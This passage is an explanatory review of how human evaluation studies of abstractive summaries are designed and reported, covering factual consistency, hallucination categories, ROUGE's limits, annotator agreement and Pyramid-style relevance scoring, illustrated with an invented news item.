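# Human evaluation of factual consistency and relevance in abstractive summarisation

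## How a human rating study of summaries is built

In a human evaluation of summaries, people judge the output of automatic summarisation systems, usually to find out which system does the job best. These judges, or annotators, read each summary and answer one or more questions about it. In most studies, they also see the document it summarises (the source). The two central properties are factual consistency and relevance. Factual consistency, which many papers call faithfulness, means that the source supports every statement in the summary. Relevance, or salience, is the degree to which a summary contains the important points of its source and leaves out the rest.

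Factual consistency is a worry chiefly with abstractive summarisation, in which a system composes new wording. An extractive system picks sentences from the source and copies them, so that each sentence of the summary, whatever it loses out of context, at least stands in the source. A system that composes afresh can put the right words together wrongly. Take an invented news item:

> Harwick council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street pool in March. Repairs would have cost £2 million. Campaigners said they would appeal. The pool opened in 1968.

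And five summaries of it, also invented:

- A: The council has voted to close the pool in March and campaigners plan to appeal.
- B: Campaigners voted 7 to 4 to close the pool.
- C: The council, in Yorkshire, voted to close the pool.
- D: The pool opened in 1968.
- E: The council is closing the pool because repairs cost too much.

D is extractive. It copies a whole sentence from the source, which is accurate but of little use to anyone who wants the news. The other four are abstractive. A gives the news correctly. B has the wrong people voting. C adds a county that isn't in the source. E is harder to judge because the source puts the decision next to the repair bill without stating that one led to the other, and reasonable readers can differ over whether E's "because" is fair.

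Real systems make mistakes like the one in B. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary by the language model BART of a news report about a hospital mix-up. In the report, one man's body was sent for cremation instead of the body of a politician with a similar surname. In the summary, the politician's body was sent to the other man's funeral.

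Most summaries fall somewhere between copying and free rewriting. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) measures this with two figures: coverage, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source, and density, roughly the average length of the stretches of text that the two share. Human-written summaries of news articles had a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.07. The small models that Wang and colleagues trained stayed much closer to the source, with coverages of 0.93 to 0.98 and densities between about 6 and 18. Summary A has a coverage of 0.80, since twelve of its fifteen words occur in the source. Summary B has a coverage of 1 even though it is false.

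### Word overlap as a substitute for judgement

Because human judgement is slow and costly, summarisation papers have long relied on ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores. ROUGE compares a system's summary with a reference summary, a model answer that a person wrote and that comes with the dataset. As Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, define the three usual variants, ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, ROUGE-2 the overlap in pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed. Dividing the number of shared words by the length of the summary gives precision; dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The figure in most tables is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which for ROUGE-1 works out as

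F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

If A, which has 15 words, is the reference, B scores 14/24, or 0.58, because it has 9 words and shares 7 of them with A. An accurate paraphrase, "Councillors have decided to shut the pool, and opponents say they will contest it", has 14 words but shares only "to", "the", "pool" and "and" with A, so it scores 8/29, or 0.28. The false summary scores twice as high as the true one. B also scores higher on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which depend partly on word order, because it keeps the phrase "to close the pool" intact. None of these calculations uses the source.

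A ROUGE score also depends heavily on which reference summary is used. Wang and colleagues print one machine summary of an article on the Hainan gibbon beside three human-written summaries of the same article. Its ROUGE-1 score is 0.54 against one of them and 0.25 against another. References are also not always good summaries, so a system can lose ROUGE points by improving on one. When Soetedjo and colleagues mixed the reference summaries with the output of four systems, annotators gave the references the lowest marks for informativeness (3.32 out of 5, against 3.99 to 4.31 for the systems) and ranked them last overall.

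### Two collections of news

Much of the evidence about rating studies comes from two datasets of English news articles. CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with a reference summary of about three sentences, often close to the article's wording. XSum's reference summaries are single sentences that give the main point and copy little from the article. In Wang and colleagues' samples, articles averaged about 600 words in CNN/DailyMail and 420 in XSum.

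The difference affects annotators as well as systems. A three-sentence summary with one bad sentence is partly right, so an annotator has to decide how much to lower its score, whereas a one-sentence summary with a wrong name may deserve no credit. XSum also requires more rewriting, and Soetedjo and colleagues say it is characterised by frequent hallucinations (content that the source does not support). A finding from one dataset therefore may not hold on the other.

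### From a sample of articles to a tested difference

A study begins with a sample of sources, which researchers normally draw at random from data held out from training. Soetedjo and colleagues took 50 articles from CNN/DailyMail, and Wang and colleagues took 30 from each dataset. Samples are small because somebody has to read every article.

Each system then summarises every article in the sample. The main choice at this step is summary length, since a longer summary has room for more of the important points but also for more mistakes. Soetedjo and colleagues set no limit, and the language model Llama-3 produced on average 139 tokens (words or pieces of words) per CNN/DailyMail article and 116 per XSum article. Models trained on those datasets produced around 80 and 30. Wang and colleagues asked their large models for three sentences on both datasets, although an XSum reference has only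 one. Researchers may also have the reference summary rated alongside the others. It is good practice to hide which system wrote each summary and to shuffle the order, since people may favour whatever they read first.

The next step is to word the question, which can affect which summary ranks highest. If annotators check each statement against the source, A and D should both rank highest. If they look for the important points, A should still rank first, but D should rank last. The names that papers give these questions don't reliably indicate what is being rated. In Soetedjo and colleagues' instructions, "factuality" means factual consistency, or agreement with the source, rather than truth in the world. Their "informativeness" covers one half of relevance, the presence of the key points. Wang and colleagues ask about "completeness" and "conciseness", which together roughly cover both halves.

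The most common response format is a Likert-type rating, a score on a short ordered scale such as 1 to 5. Annotators can also rank the summaries of one article, choose between two of them, pick the best and worst of a set (best-worst scaling), or answer yes or no.

The researchers then need annotators and a plan for who judges what. Three judgements per summary is a common choice, but Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, point out that for 100 summaries these may come from three people who each judged everything or from 300 who each judged one summary. If one of the three people dislikes a certain system's style, that affects a third of the data. Steen and Markert divided their own rating experiment among 60 people, none of whom saw more than five articles.

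Researchers then aggregate the judgements, most simply by averaging the annotators' ratings for each summary and then averaging each system's summary scores over all the articles. If three annotators rate the factual consistency of B at 1, 1 and 2, B's score is 1.33. This averaging can hide errors. If the other 49 summaries from the same system all score 5, the system's mean is 4.93, and a reader of the results table would not suspect that one summary misstated who voted. For preferences, researchers can use a majority rule instead of the mean. In Wang and colleagues' study, a summary won an article when at least two of three annotators chose it.

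The last step is to test whether the difference between two systems could be due to chance in the sample. On XSum, Wang and colleagues' new system won on 40 per cent of the 30 articles, lost on 20 per cent and tied on the rest, which is twelve wins, six losses and twelve ties. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as twelve to six, in either direction, would occur about 24 times in 100. A statistical test calculates this probability, and researchers by convention call a difference significant when the probability is below 5 per cent. The new system won twice as often as its rival, but with so few articles the difference is not significant.

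### What papers reported from 2017 to 2019

Steen and Markert examined how often summarisation researchers took these steps and how fully they reported them. They searched the papers from those three years in seven of the field's main conferences and journals and found 105 that presented a new system for summarising whole texts. Only 58 included a new comparative evaluation by human annotators. Steen and Markert call this troubling, given the evidence that ROUGE and similar scores predict human ratings of modern systems poorly.

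The 58 papers contained 95 studies. Likert-type ratings were the most common format, used in 43 studies, while pairwise choices and question answering were used in 14 each. In a question-answering study, annotators try to answer questions about the source from the summary alone. Samples were typically small, with 41 studies using 20 to 34 documents and only 18 using 100 or more. Sixty-five studies evaluated content, a category in which Steen and Markert included informativeness, coverage, focus and relevance. Only eight evaluated faithfulness, or whether the summary's points were accurate, even though abstractive neural systems were spreading at the time.

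Reporting was weakest on the details that determine how far to trust a result. Of the 95 studies, 47 reported no statistical test or other measure of uncertainty. Another 34 used a t-test or an analysis of variance, standard tests that assume independent judgements, although in almost all studies the same annotator judged several summaries from the same system. Steen and Markert's simulations show that using these tests on such data can produce false positives up to eight times as often as it should. Fifty-eight studies did not give the total number of annotators. Only 26 described their design in full: 6 of the 49 crowdsourced studies and 20 of the other 46. Readers need this information most for crowdsourced studies, because researchers know least about their annotators there. One of the two authors classified the studies and consulted the other on difficult cases, so the counts for smaller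 categories may contain some errors, but the overall picture is unlikely to be wrong.

### Three papers from 2026

Three recent papers give an idea of what researchers now report, though they are too few to serve as a survey. Wang and colleagues and Soetedjo and colleagues both compared systems using annotators recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowdsourcing marketplace that closed on 30 September 2026. Zhou and colleagues, who studied the summarisation of long financial reports, used human ratings to check an automatic score rather than to rank systems. They split machine summaries into single claims and had annotators rate each claim against the relevant passages and tables.

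| | Wang and colleagues | Soetedjo and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 30 articles from each news dataset | 50 CNN/DailyMail articles | 150 financial-report test cases |
| Unit judged | Whole summary | Whole summary | Single claim |
| Question on consistency | Faithfulness | Factuality | Support for numbers, for analysis, and for the link between them |
| Format | 1–5 rating and preference | 1–5 rating and ranking | 1–5 rating |
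| Annotators | 3 per item, total not given | 3 per item, total not given | 3 in all |
| Agreement | Not given | 0.70 (Kendall's tau) | 0.48 to 0.60 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Test between systems | Paired t-test | None on the human ratings | Not applicable |

All three studies included a question about factual consistency, which was rare before 2020, but the older gaps in reporting remain. Neither crowdsourced study reports the total number of annotators, so readers cannot tell how much a few people's preferences shaped the scores. Wang and colleagues report significant gains in completeness on both datasets, but they used a t-test, which assumes independent judgements.

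Soetedjo and colleagues' results show why human ratings need a significance test. They conclude that human evaluation confirms the superior factuality of their method, but only one of its three variants scored above the unmodified baseline, with an average of 4.87 against 4.79. The other two averaged 4.77 and 4.74. With 50 articles, a single summary dropping from 5 to 1 would produce a gap of 0.08. They tested their automatic scores for significance, with a correction for multiple comparisons, but not their human ratings. Their agreement figure of 0.70 also needs careful reading, because it reflects only the two annotators who agreed best on each article. They compared the rankings of every pair of annotators, kept the highest of the three correlations for each article, and averaged those.

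## Factual consistency: when a summary changes or invents details

A summary is factually consistent if the source supports what it says, so an annotator can in principle judge consistency from the two texts alone. Factuality means that what the summary says is true, whether or not the source contains it, so an annotator may have to look things up.

Most consistent summaries are also true, but a summary can have either property without the other. Suppose the reporter who wrote the item about the Harwick pool gave the vote as 7 to 4 when the real count was 8 to 3. A summary that repeats 7 to 4 is consistent but false. Summary C ("The council, in Yorkshire, voted to close the pool") is inconsistent because it adds the county, but it may well be true.

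Researchers do not use these words uniformly. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists faithfulness, factual errors and factual consistency among the terms for one phenomenon. "Factuality" causes the most trouble because some papers use it for agreement with the source, as Soetedjo and colleagues do, and others for truth in the world. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses it for consistency with the input and expressly not for universal truth. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) likewise checks summaries against the article. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) mean truth in the world, and the title of their paper, *Hallucinated but Factual!*, would be a contradiction under the other definition. Two papers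 can therefore report different "factuality" rates for the same summaries and both be correct.

### Changed details and added details

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divide hallucinations, or unsupported content, into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that a reader could not infer from the source. They do not count paraphrases as hallucinations.

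Their main example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but Khan had not held the office. Another summary called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name does not appear in the article.

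Summary B ("Campaigners voted 7 to 4 to close the pool") is clearly intrinsic because it gives the correct vote but attributes it to the wrong people. Summary C is extrinsic even if the county is correct. An editor can correct C by deleting "in Yorkshire" but has to replace "Campaigners" in B with "The council". In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022), annotators asked to correct machine summaries likewise tended to remove extrinsic errors and replace intrinsic ones.

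Summary E ("The council is closing the pool because repairs cost too much") fits the definitions less well. If a reader may infer the reason from the order of the sentences in the source, E contains no hallucination. If not, the error could be intrinsic, because the closure and the repair bill both come from the source, or extrinsic, because the causal claim is new. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, acknowledge that the field has no standard treatment of inference or world knowledge and that the outcome depends on the annotators. They add that the models of the time rarely produced such cases.

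Errors of inference are more common in summaries of stories than in summaries of news. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had language models summarise short stories, including one told from a dog's viewpoint. In that story, a girl the dog knows, who has "strange tubes and tanks", disappears after the dog sees a van with a blaring alarm. In the summary, the dog learns that she has gone to hospital. The annotators marked this as an error because the summary attributes to the dog an inference that only the reader can make.

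The balance between intrinsic and extrinsic errors depends on the dataset. Goyal and Durrett examined 100 of BART's summaries of XSum articles and classed 60 per cent of the errors as extrinsic. In a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten models, only 14 per cent contained errors, and most of those were intrinsic. Many arose when a system shortened or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

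### Maynez and colleagues' study of XSum

Maynez and colleagues randomly sampled 500 articles from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each: the reference and one from each of four systems. PtGen could copy words directly from the source. TConvS2S used a convolutional network. TranS2S was a transformer trained from scratch, while BertS2S was a transformer that started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. All four are much weaker than current language models, so their error rates are now of historical interest, but the study shaped how later researchers ask about hallucination.

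The annotators were fluent in English and learned the categories in two pilot studies. Three of them judged each of the 2,500 summaries, highlighting any words that the article did not support and labelling each highlighted passage as intrinsic or extrinsic. Their instructions were to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. The table shows the percentage of summaries in each category.

| | PtGen | TConvS2S | TranS2S | BertS2S | Reference |
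|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | 19.9 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 63.3 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Either kind | 75.3 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Faithful | 24.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| Faithful or true | 27.3 | 26.9 | 25.3 | 34.7 | Not judged |

Between 73 and 79 per cent of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, but so did 76.9 per cent of the references, which BBC journalists had written. An XSum reference is the article's introductory sentence, and the source is the rest of the article, which often lacks true details given in the introduction. In the Goldsmith example, the reference gives the year of the election, 2016, which is not in the source. Systems trained on such pairs learn to add details of their own.

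The references had far fewer intrinsic hallucinations than any system's summaries, and some of the hallucinations they did have may also have been true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. If the journalist's summary includes "President Obama", that counts as an intrinsic hallucination.

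On this measure, two of the four systems did better than the journalists. It also follows that comparing summaries with XSum references can reward hallucination. Liu, Deb and colleagues had annotators correct the factual errors in machine summaries of XSum articles, and the average ROUGE-1 score against the references fell from 48.0 to 40.3. They suggest that the references and the uncorrected summaries contained similar errors, which had raised the overlap between them.

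Maynez and colleagues then asked how much of the hallucinated content was true. Three annotators judged each of the 1,869 system summaries that had been marked as containing a hallucination as true or false, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. The study left out the reference summaries, which the researchers presumed to be true. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged it true.

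Even with BertS2S, the best system, 73.1 per cent of summaries contained a hallucination, and only 7.8 per cent were hallucinated but true. These figures imply that about 89 per cent of its hallucinated summaries were erroneous, though Maynez and colleagues put the share at over 90 per cent. For PtGen, the share was about 97 per cent.

The annotators judged whole summaries, so this does not mean that nine in ten of the added details were false. For example, a fifth system, which the researchers left out of the human study, correctly added "2016" to its summary of the Goldsmith article, but the summary was still wrong because the system also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

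### How many annotators must agree

The figures also depend on a counting rule. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. Suppose one annotator highlights "in Yorkshire" in summary C, the second highlights only "Yorkshire" and the third highlights nothing. No word has three marks, so C counts as faithful. Under a majority rule, C would count as hallucinated because two of the three annotators marked "Yorkshire".

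Under the unanimity rule, about 1,530 of the 2,000 system summaries, or 77 per cent, count as containing a hallucination. The second stage covered 1,869 summaries, or 93 per cent, apparently including every summary that at least one annotator had marked. A majority rule would give a figure between the two.

Requiring unanimity makes the study lenient about how often systems hallucinated but strict about how often hallucinated summaries were true. A single dissenting annotator can be enough for a summary to count as free of hallucination in the first stage, and is enough for it to count as erroneous in the second. A majority rule would probably raise both the hallucination rate and the share of hallucinated summaries counted as true.

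The annotators agreed fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was between 0.67 and 0.73 for labels on individual words, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for judgements of whether a whole summary was true.

### FRANK's types of error

A developer can't tell from a hallucination rate what is going wrong, so Pagnoni and colleagues devised a finer, three-level classification for FRANK, their dataset of human judgements. The first level covers errors within a single statement, which can affect the relation, the participants or the circumstances. The second covers errors between statements, which affect references back to something mentioned earlier, or the logical and temporal links. The third covers statements that annotators cannot check against the article because the information is not there or the grammar makes them meaningless.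 The examples here are invented and use the Harwick item.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The event or relation itself | The council refused to close the pool. |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | Campaigners voted 7 to 4 to close the pool. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner and so on | The council voted on Monday to close the pool. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar word with a wrong or missing antecedent | The pool will close in March. They said they would appeal. |
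| Discourse link | The order of events or the logical connection | The council voted to close the pool after campaigners said they would appeal. |
| Outside the article | Information that the source does not contain | The council, in Yorkshire, voted to close the pool. |
| Grammar | Wording too garbled to have a clear meaning | The pool voted council have closing in repairs. |

Under this scheme, an annotator who rejects the "because" in summary E would label it a discourse link error, without having to decide whether the causal claim is intrinsic or extrinsic. The annotator would still have to decide whether to reject it, and the scheme provides no way to do so.

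Pagnoni and colleagues used 250 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, each summarised by five systems, and 250 from XSum, each summarised by four. This gave 2,250 summaries containing 4,942 sentences. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, three annotators judged each sentence with the rest of the summary in view. They decided whether the sentence was factually consistent and, if not, chose one or more types of error. Annotators first had to complete a tutorial and score over 85 per cent on a qualification test.

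By majority vote, 60 per cent of the summaries contained at least one error, with rates of 92 per cent for XSum and 43 per cent for CNN/DailyMail. The most common error in XSum was information from outside the article, followed by entity errors. Entity and coreference errors were the most common in CNN/DailyMail. Coreference errors hardly occur in XSum's single-sentence summaries.

The researchers took the XSum summaries from the outputs that Maynez and colleagues had collected from four systems, but the rates rose from 73–79 per cent to 84–97 per cent. PtGen had the second-lowest rate in the earlier study but tied with TranS2S for the highest in this one. The change from unanimity to a majority probably explains part of the increase, but the annotators were also different, the sample of articles was smaller, and garbled grammar now counted as a factual error.

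### Agreement on the kind of error

FRANK's annotators agreed more on whether a sentence was wrong (kappa = 0.58) than on the type of error (kappa = 0.39), even though Pagnoni and colleagues calculated the second figure only on sentences that all three annotators had called wrong.

When two annotators chose a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error in about 70 per cent of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues' explanation is that annotators who have just read the article know whom a pronoun refers to and do not notice that the summary never introduced that person. Annotators also confused relation errors, and to a lesser degree circumstance errors, with information from outside the article. Some thought a claim distorted the article, while others thought the article did not address it.

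That is close to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and Liu, Deb and colleagues measured annotator agreement on that distinction directly. For their dataset, DeFacto, Mechanical Turk annotators judged whether each of 2,561 summaries of XSum articles by the summarisation model PEGASUS contained any factual error, and whether it contained intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors or both. Most summaries received one judgement, but 100 received three. On these 100, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the presence of any error, 0.56 for extrinsic errors and 0.19 for intrinsic errors.

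The weakness is thus confined to the intrinsic label, probably for two reasons. First, intrinsic errors were rarer, appearing in 22 per cent of the summaries against 59 per cent for extrinsic errors. When a label is rare, annotators agree mostly by not using it, and correcting for chance discounts most of that agreement. Second, with only 100 summaries, a few disputed cases can change the figure considerably.

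The other likely reason is that the definitions overlap, since a wrong detail can both distort the source and add something new to it. Maynez and colleagues call "Zac Goldwin" extrinsic because there was no MP of that name. An annotator who has just read about Zac Goldsmith could just as reasonably call it a garbled version of a name in the source. "On Monday" in the table of error types is ambiguous in the same way, because it contradicts the source with a word that the source does not contain.

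Better-prepared annotators can tell the kinds of error apart. Goyal and Durrett each annotated the same 50 summaries. They agreed on which words were wrong 74 per cent of the time and, where they had marked the same words, on the category 84 per cent of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance, and the two annotators had designed the categories themselves. In Cao and colleagues' study, two authors and three graduate students labelled single names, dates and numbers, and reached a kappa of 0.81 across four categories. The problem may therefore lie more with crowd workers and whole-summary labels than with the distinction itself. Until a study separates these causes, a crowdsourced breakdown of errors by kind deserves more caution than the overall error rate from the same annotators.

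### Whether a true addition is an error

Researchers also disagree about whether annotators should count details like "Yorkshire" as errors, since the source does not contain them but they may be correct. DeFacto includes a BBC story about claims that a wildlife programme had faked a chase between an iguana and some snakes. The summary correctly named the programme as *Planet Earth II*, but the source did not give the name, so the annotator marked an error and removed the title.

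One argument for this strict rule is that an annotator can apply it with the article alone, whereas checking whether an addition is true can take a web search, which may fail. Cao and colleagues had to count details as false when they could find nothing online to prove or disprove them. The strict rule also protects readers who want to know what a particular document contains. Someone who reads that the Harwick report places the town in Yorkshire, and then cites the report for it, has been misled even if the county is right. In the systems that Maynez and colleagues studied, few hallucinated summaries were true, so a ban on all additions would have excluded few true summaries.

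Maynez and colleagues nevertheless argued that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are true given the source and background knowledge. They argued that people draw on what they know when they write summaries, and that a good sports report or a summary for a particular audience depends on this knowledge. They also noted that researchers had not reached a consensus.

Cao and colleagues strengthened this case a year later. In one example, an article about the European Union's response to the migrant crisis refers only to "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao and colleagues labelled the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 of BART's summaries of XSum articles. The source supported 1,921 of these details. Another 862 were additions, of which 441 were true, and the remaining 55 were intrinsic errors.

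About half of the additions were true, compared with roughly one in ten for the best system in the earlier study. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Cao and colleagues counted single details, while Maynez and colleagues counted whole summaries, where one false detail makes the whole summary count as false. But the choice of rule clearly affects the error rate. Under the strict rule, 32 per cent of the details in BART's summaries were errors, compared with 17 per cent if true additions are acceptable. Nearly half of the additions were still false or impossible to confirm, so researchers who permit additions have to check them.

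More recently, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argued in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that the strict rule is unfair to human writers, who more often add context on purpose, while language models more often invent it. They tested this with automatic fact-checking methods that split each summary into single claims and look for evidence for each. One of their datasets pairs scientific papers with news articles for general readers. When the methods could use only the scientific paper as evidence, they found support for 69 per cent of the claims in the human-written summaries and an average of 74 per cent in those of five current language models. When the methods could also search the web, they found support for a larger share of the claims in the human-written summaries than in the models' summaries.

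The reversal appeared only where writers had to explain technical material to outsiders, which is where background knowledge is most useful. On the other four datasets, which included news and legislation, the human writers scored about 6 points higher than the models even under the strict rule. The result also rests on automatic checkers, so it does not show how human annotators would have responded to the two rules.

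### What studies told their annotators

In practice, whether a detail missing from the source counts as an error depends on the wording of the instructions, and many instructions are strict. SummEval, a widely used set of ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries, defined a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the source entails, meaning they must be true if the source is. Dreyer and colleagues told annotators to reject any fact that the articles did not mention, and gave the example of a summary that puts a fire at 2 a.m. when no article gives the time. Goyal and Durrett asked annotators whether the article supported each claim, and warned that a claim could be incorrect because it introduced new information.

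Subbiah and colleagues told annotators to check that the events and details in a summary were supported by the story and did not misrepresent it, but to ignore commentary, such as a sentence about the story's theme of friendship. Annotators therefore didn't have to decide whether a story supports an interpretation of its meaning, but they did have to distinguish plot from commentary.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues told their human annotators to check each claim against the source first. Annotators could then use credible outside references such as Wikipedia for widely accepted general knowledge that the source takes for granted. The guideline's description of the top score is looser and accepts any claim that such references can verify. An obscure but true detail missing from the source could therefore pass under the scoring description but fail under the checking instructions. Annotators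 still agreed well, with alphas for faithfulness between 0.72 and 0.78, although the researchers had already excluded those whose ratings diverged most from the others'.

Applied to the Harwick summaries, the instructions would probably give these results:

| Instruction | B: wrong voters | C: added county, if true | E: inferred reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Error | Error | Error |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Error | Error | Error, since the source mentions no reason |
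| Maynez and colleagues, first stage | Error | Error | Depends on whether the annotator accepts the inference |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Error | Error | Depends on whether the annotator accepts the inference |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | Error | Acceptable | Acceptable if the annotator accepts the inference or finds outside confirmation |

Only B gets the same verdict throughout. Annotators apply their own definitions when the instructions leave room for interpretation. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes many disagreements over hallucination labels, both between language models and human annotators and among the people who adjudicated between them. It attributes these partly to different ideas of what a hallucination is, and recommends more detailed instructions and a clear framework.

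A study can also avoid choosing between the rules by asking about support and truth separately, as Maynez and colleagues did. They found that 26.9 per cent of BertS2S summaries were faithful and 34.7 per cent were faithful or true, so readers can use whichever figure suits their purpose. This approach requires a second round of annotation, in which people search for evidence beyond the article. A single rating that mixes the two questions takes less work, but readers can't separate the answers afterwards.

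## Relevance: whether a summary captures the key points

A relevant summary includes "all and only important information", as Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) put it in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. Summary D ("The pool opened in 1968") is consistent with the source but leaves out important information, the closure. A copy of the whole Harwick item would also fail this test because it would include the unimportant details.

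Relevance is harder to judge than consistency because a source doesn't mark its important points. Anyone can confirm from the Harwick item that the pool opened in 1968, but nothing in the item shows that the vote matters more than the repair bill. A swimmer may care most about the closing date, while a local taxpayer may care most about the £2 million.

### How far readers agree on what matters

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, argue that importance depends heavily on what readers expect and already know. To measure the effect, they had five annotators summarise each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. In one version of the task, annotators covered whatever they thought most important, and in the other, their summaries had to answer three questions other workers had written about the article. The table shows how many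 sentences per article the annotators agreed on.

| Annotators who highlighted the sentence | Free choice | Guided by questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least 2 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least 3 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least 4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| All 5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, but when annotators chose freely which sentences to highlight, a majority agreed on fewer than one per article. This is partly because each annotator highlighted only about 1.6 sentences. If five people highlighted that many at random, a majority would agree on about 0.13 sentences per article, so the annotators agreed roughly five times as often as expected by chance. Giving annotators questions to guide their choice more than doubled majority agreement.

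These counts probably understate agreement about content, because two annotators can take the same fact from different sentences. One article reported that the letters from the old Yankee Stadium sign had failed to sell at auction, and all four summaries of it that Kryściński and colleagues print include this. The two guided summaries also agree on the owner and the dates, which the questions had asked about. Of the two unguided summaries, one adds that the auction house was selling baseball memorabilia from another team, and the other mentions the minimum estimate. Readers seem to agree on the main event and differ over the supporting details, which take up most of a three-sentence summary.

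### Two standards of importance

One way to measure relevance is to show annotators the source and let them decide what is important. Kryściński and colleagues had five people rate how well each summary selected important content from the source. The method is still in use in *Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), which needed short machine-written summaries of online conversations for a larger project. Two of the researchers rated samples of these summaries for relevance and consistency on a five-point scale.

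Annotators can instead treat a reference summary as the standard and judge how much of its content the system's summary contains. They do not have to decide what matters, because the writer of the reference has already done so. But a system gets no credit for including an important point that the writer left out.

### The Pyramid method and its descendants

The best-known method of the second kind is the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004. Summaries with different content can be equally good, as Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown write in a later account, *The Pyramid Method*. The method therefore uses several reference summaries and weights each fact by how many of them include it.

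Experts first break the references into content units, each a single fact, and merge units that express the same fact. The weight of a unit is the number of references that contain it. The experts then look for each unit in the system's summary and add up the weights of those they find. Suppose that four people have written reference summaries of the Harwick item:

| Content unit | Weight | In A? | In D? |
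|---|---|---|---|
| The council will close the pool | 4 | Yes | No |
| The closure is in March | 3 | Yes | No |
| Campaigners will appeal | 2 | Yes | No |
| Repairs would have cost £2 million | 2 | No | No |
| The pool opened in 1968 | 1 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 12. The simplest of the method's several ways to normalise a score is to divide it by this total, which gives A 0.75 (9/12) and D 0.08 (1/12). If every unit counted equally, A would score 0.60 and D 0.20.

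Few evaluations used the Pyramid method because it needs trained experts and several references for every source. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, therefore designed LitePyramid, a version for crowd workers. Two workers each copied eight short facts out of every reference. The researchers removed duplicates within each reference but did not merge matching facts across references, because that is difficult and error-prone. Instead, they sampled 32 facts per topic. A fact that appeared in several references was more likely to be sampled, sometimes more than once, so the score still roughly weighted facts by frequency. Five workers then judged whether a reader could infer each fact from the system's summary, and the researchers used the majority judgement.

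Shapira and colleagues tested LitePyramid on data from DUC, a series of shared evaluations, for which experts had already produced Pyramid scores. On the 2006 data, which covered 22 systems, LitePyramid's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for experts' overall ratings of the same summaries. On the 2005 data, both figures were 0.81. This comparison favours LitePyramid because it shares its references and basic procedure with the Pyramid method. LitePyramid's scores were also fairly repeatable, which is a stronger point in its favour. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the matching for eight systems, the scores changed by 10 per cent on average, against 24 per cent for crowd workers' overall ratings in a similar earlier experiment.

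CNN/DailyMail and XSum have only one reference per article, so units can't be weighted by how many references contain them. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) adapted LitePyramid by showing workers all the units from the single reference, with four workers judging each summary. This makes the method usable on the field's main datasets, but it no longer captures the relative importance of units, as the original was designed to do. For example, if the only reference for the Harwick item mentions 1968, that fact counts as much as the closure.

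### Atomic content units

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues kept the single reference and made the units smaller. Their atomic content units are single facts with just enough context to make sense, such as "David Ospina is a goalkeeper". The researchers wrote all the units themselves, which took about 150 hours. For each sentence of a reference, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each further fact. They acknowledge that nobody can define exactly when a fact is atomic and that two people may divide a sentence differently, but argue that this should not bias comparisons because every system's summary is checked against the same list.

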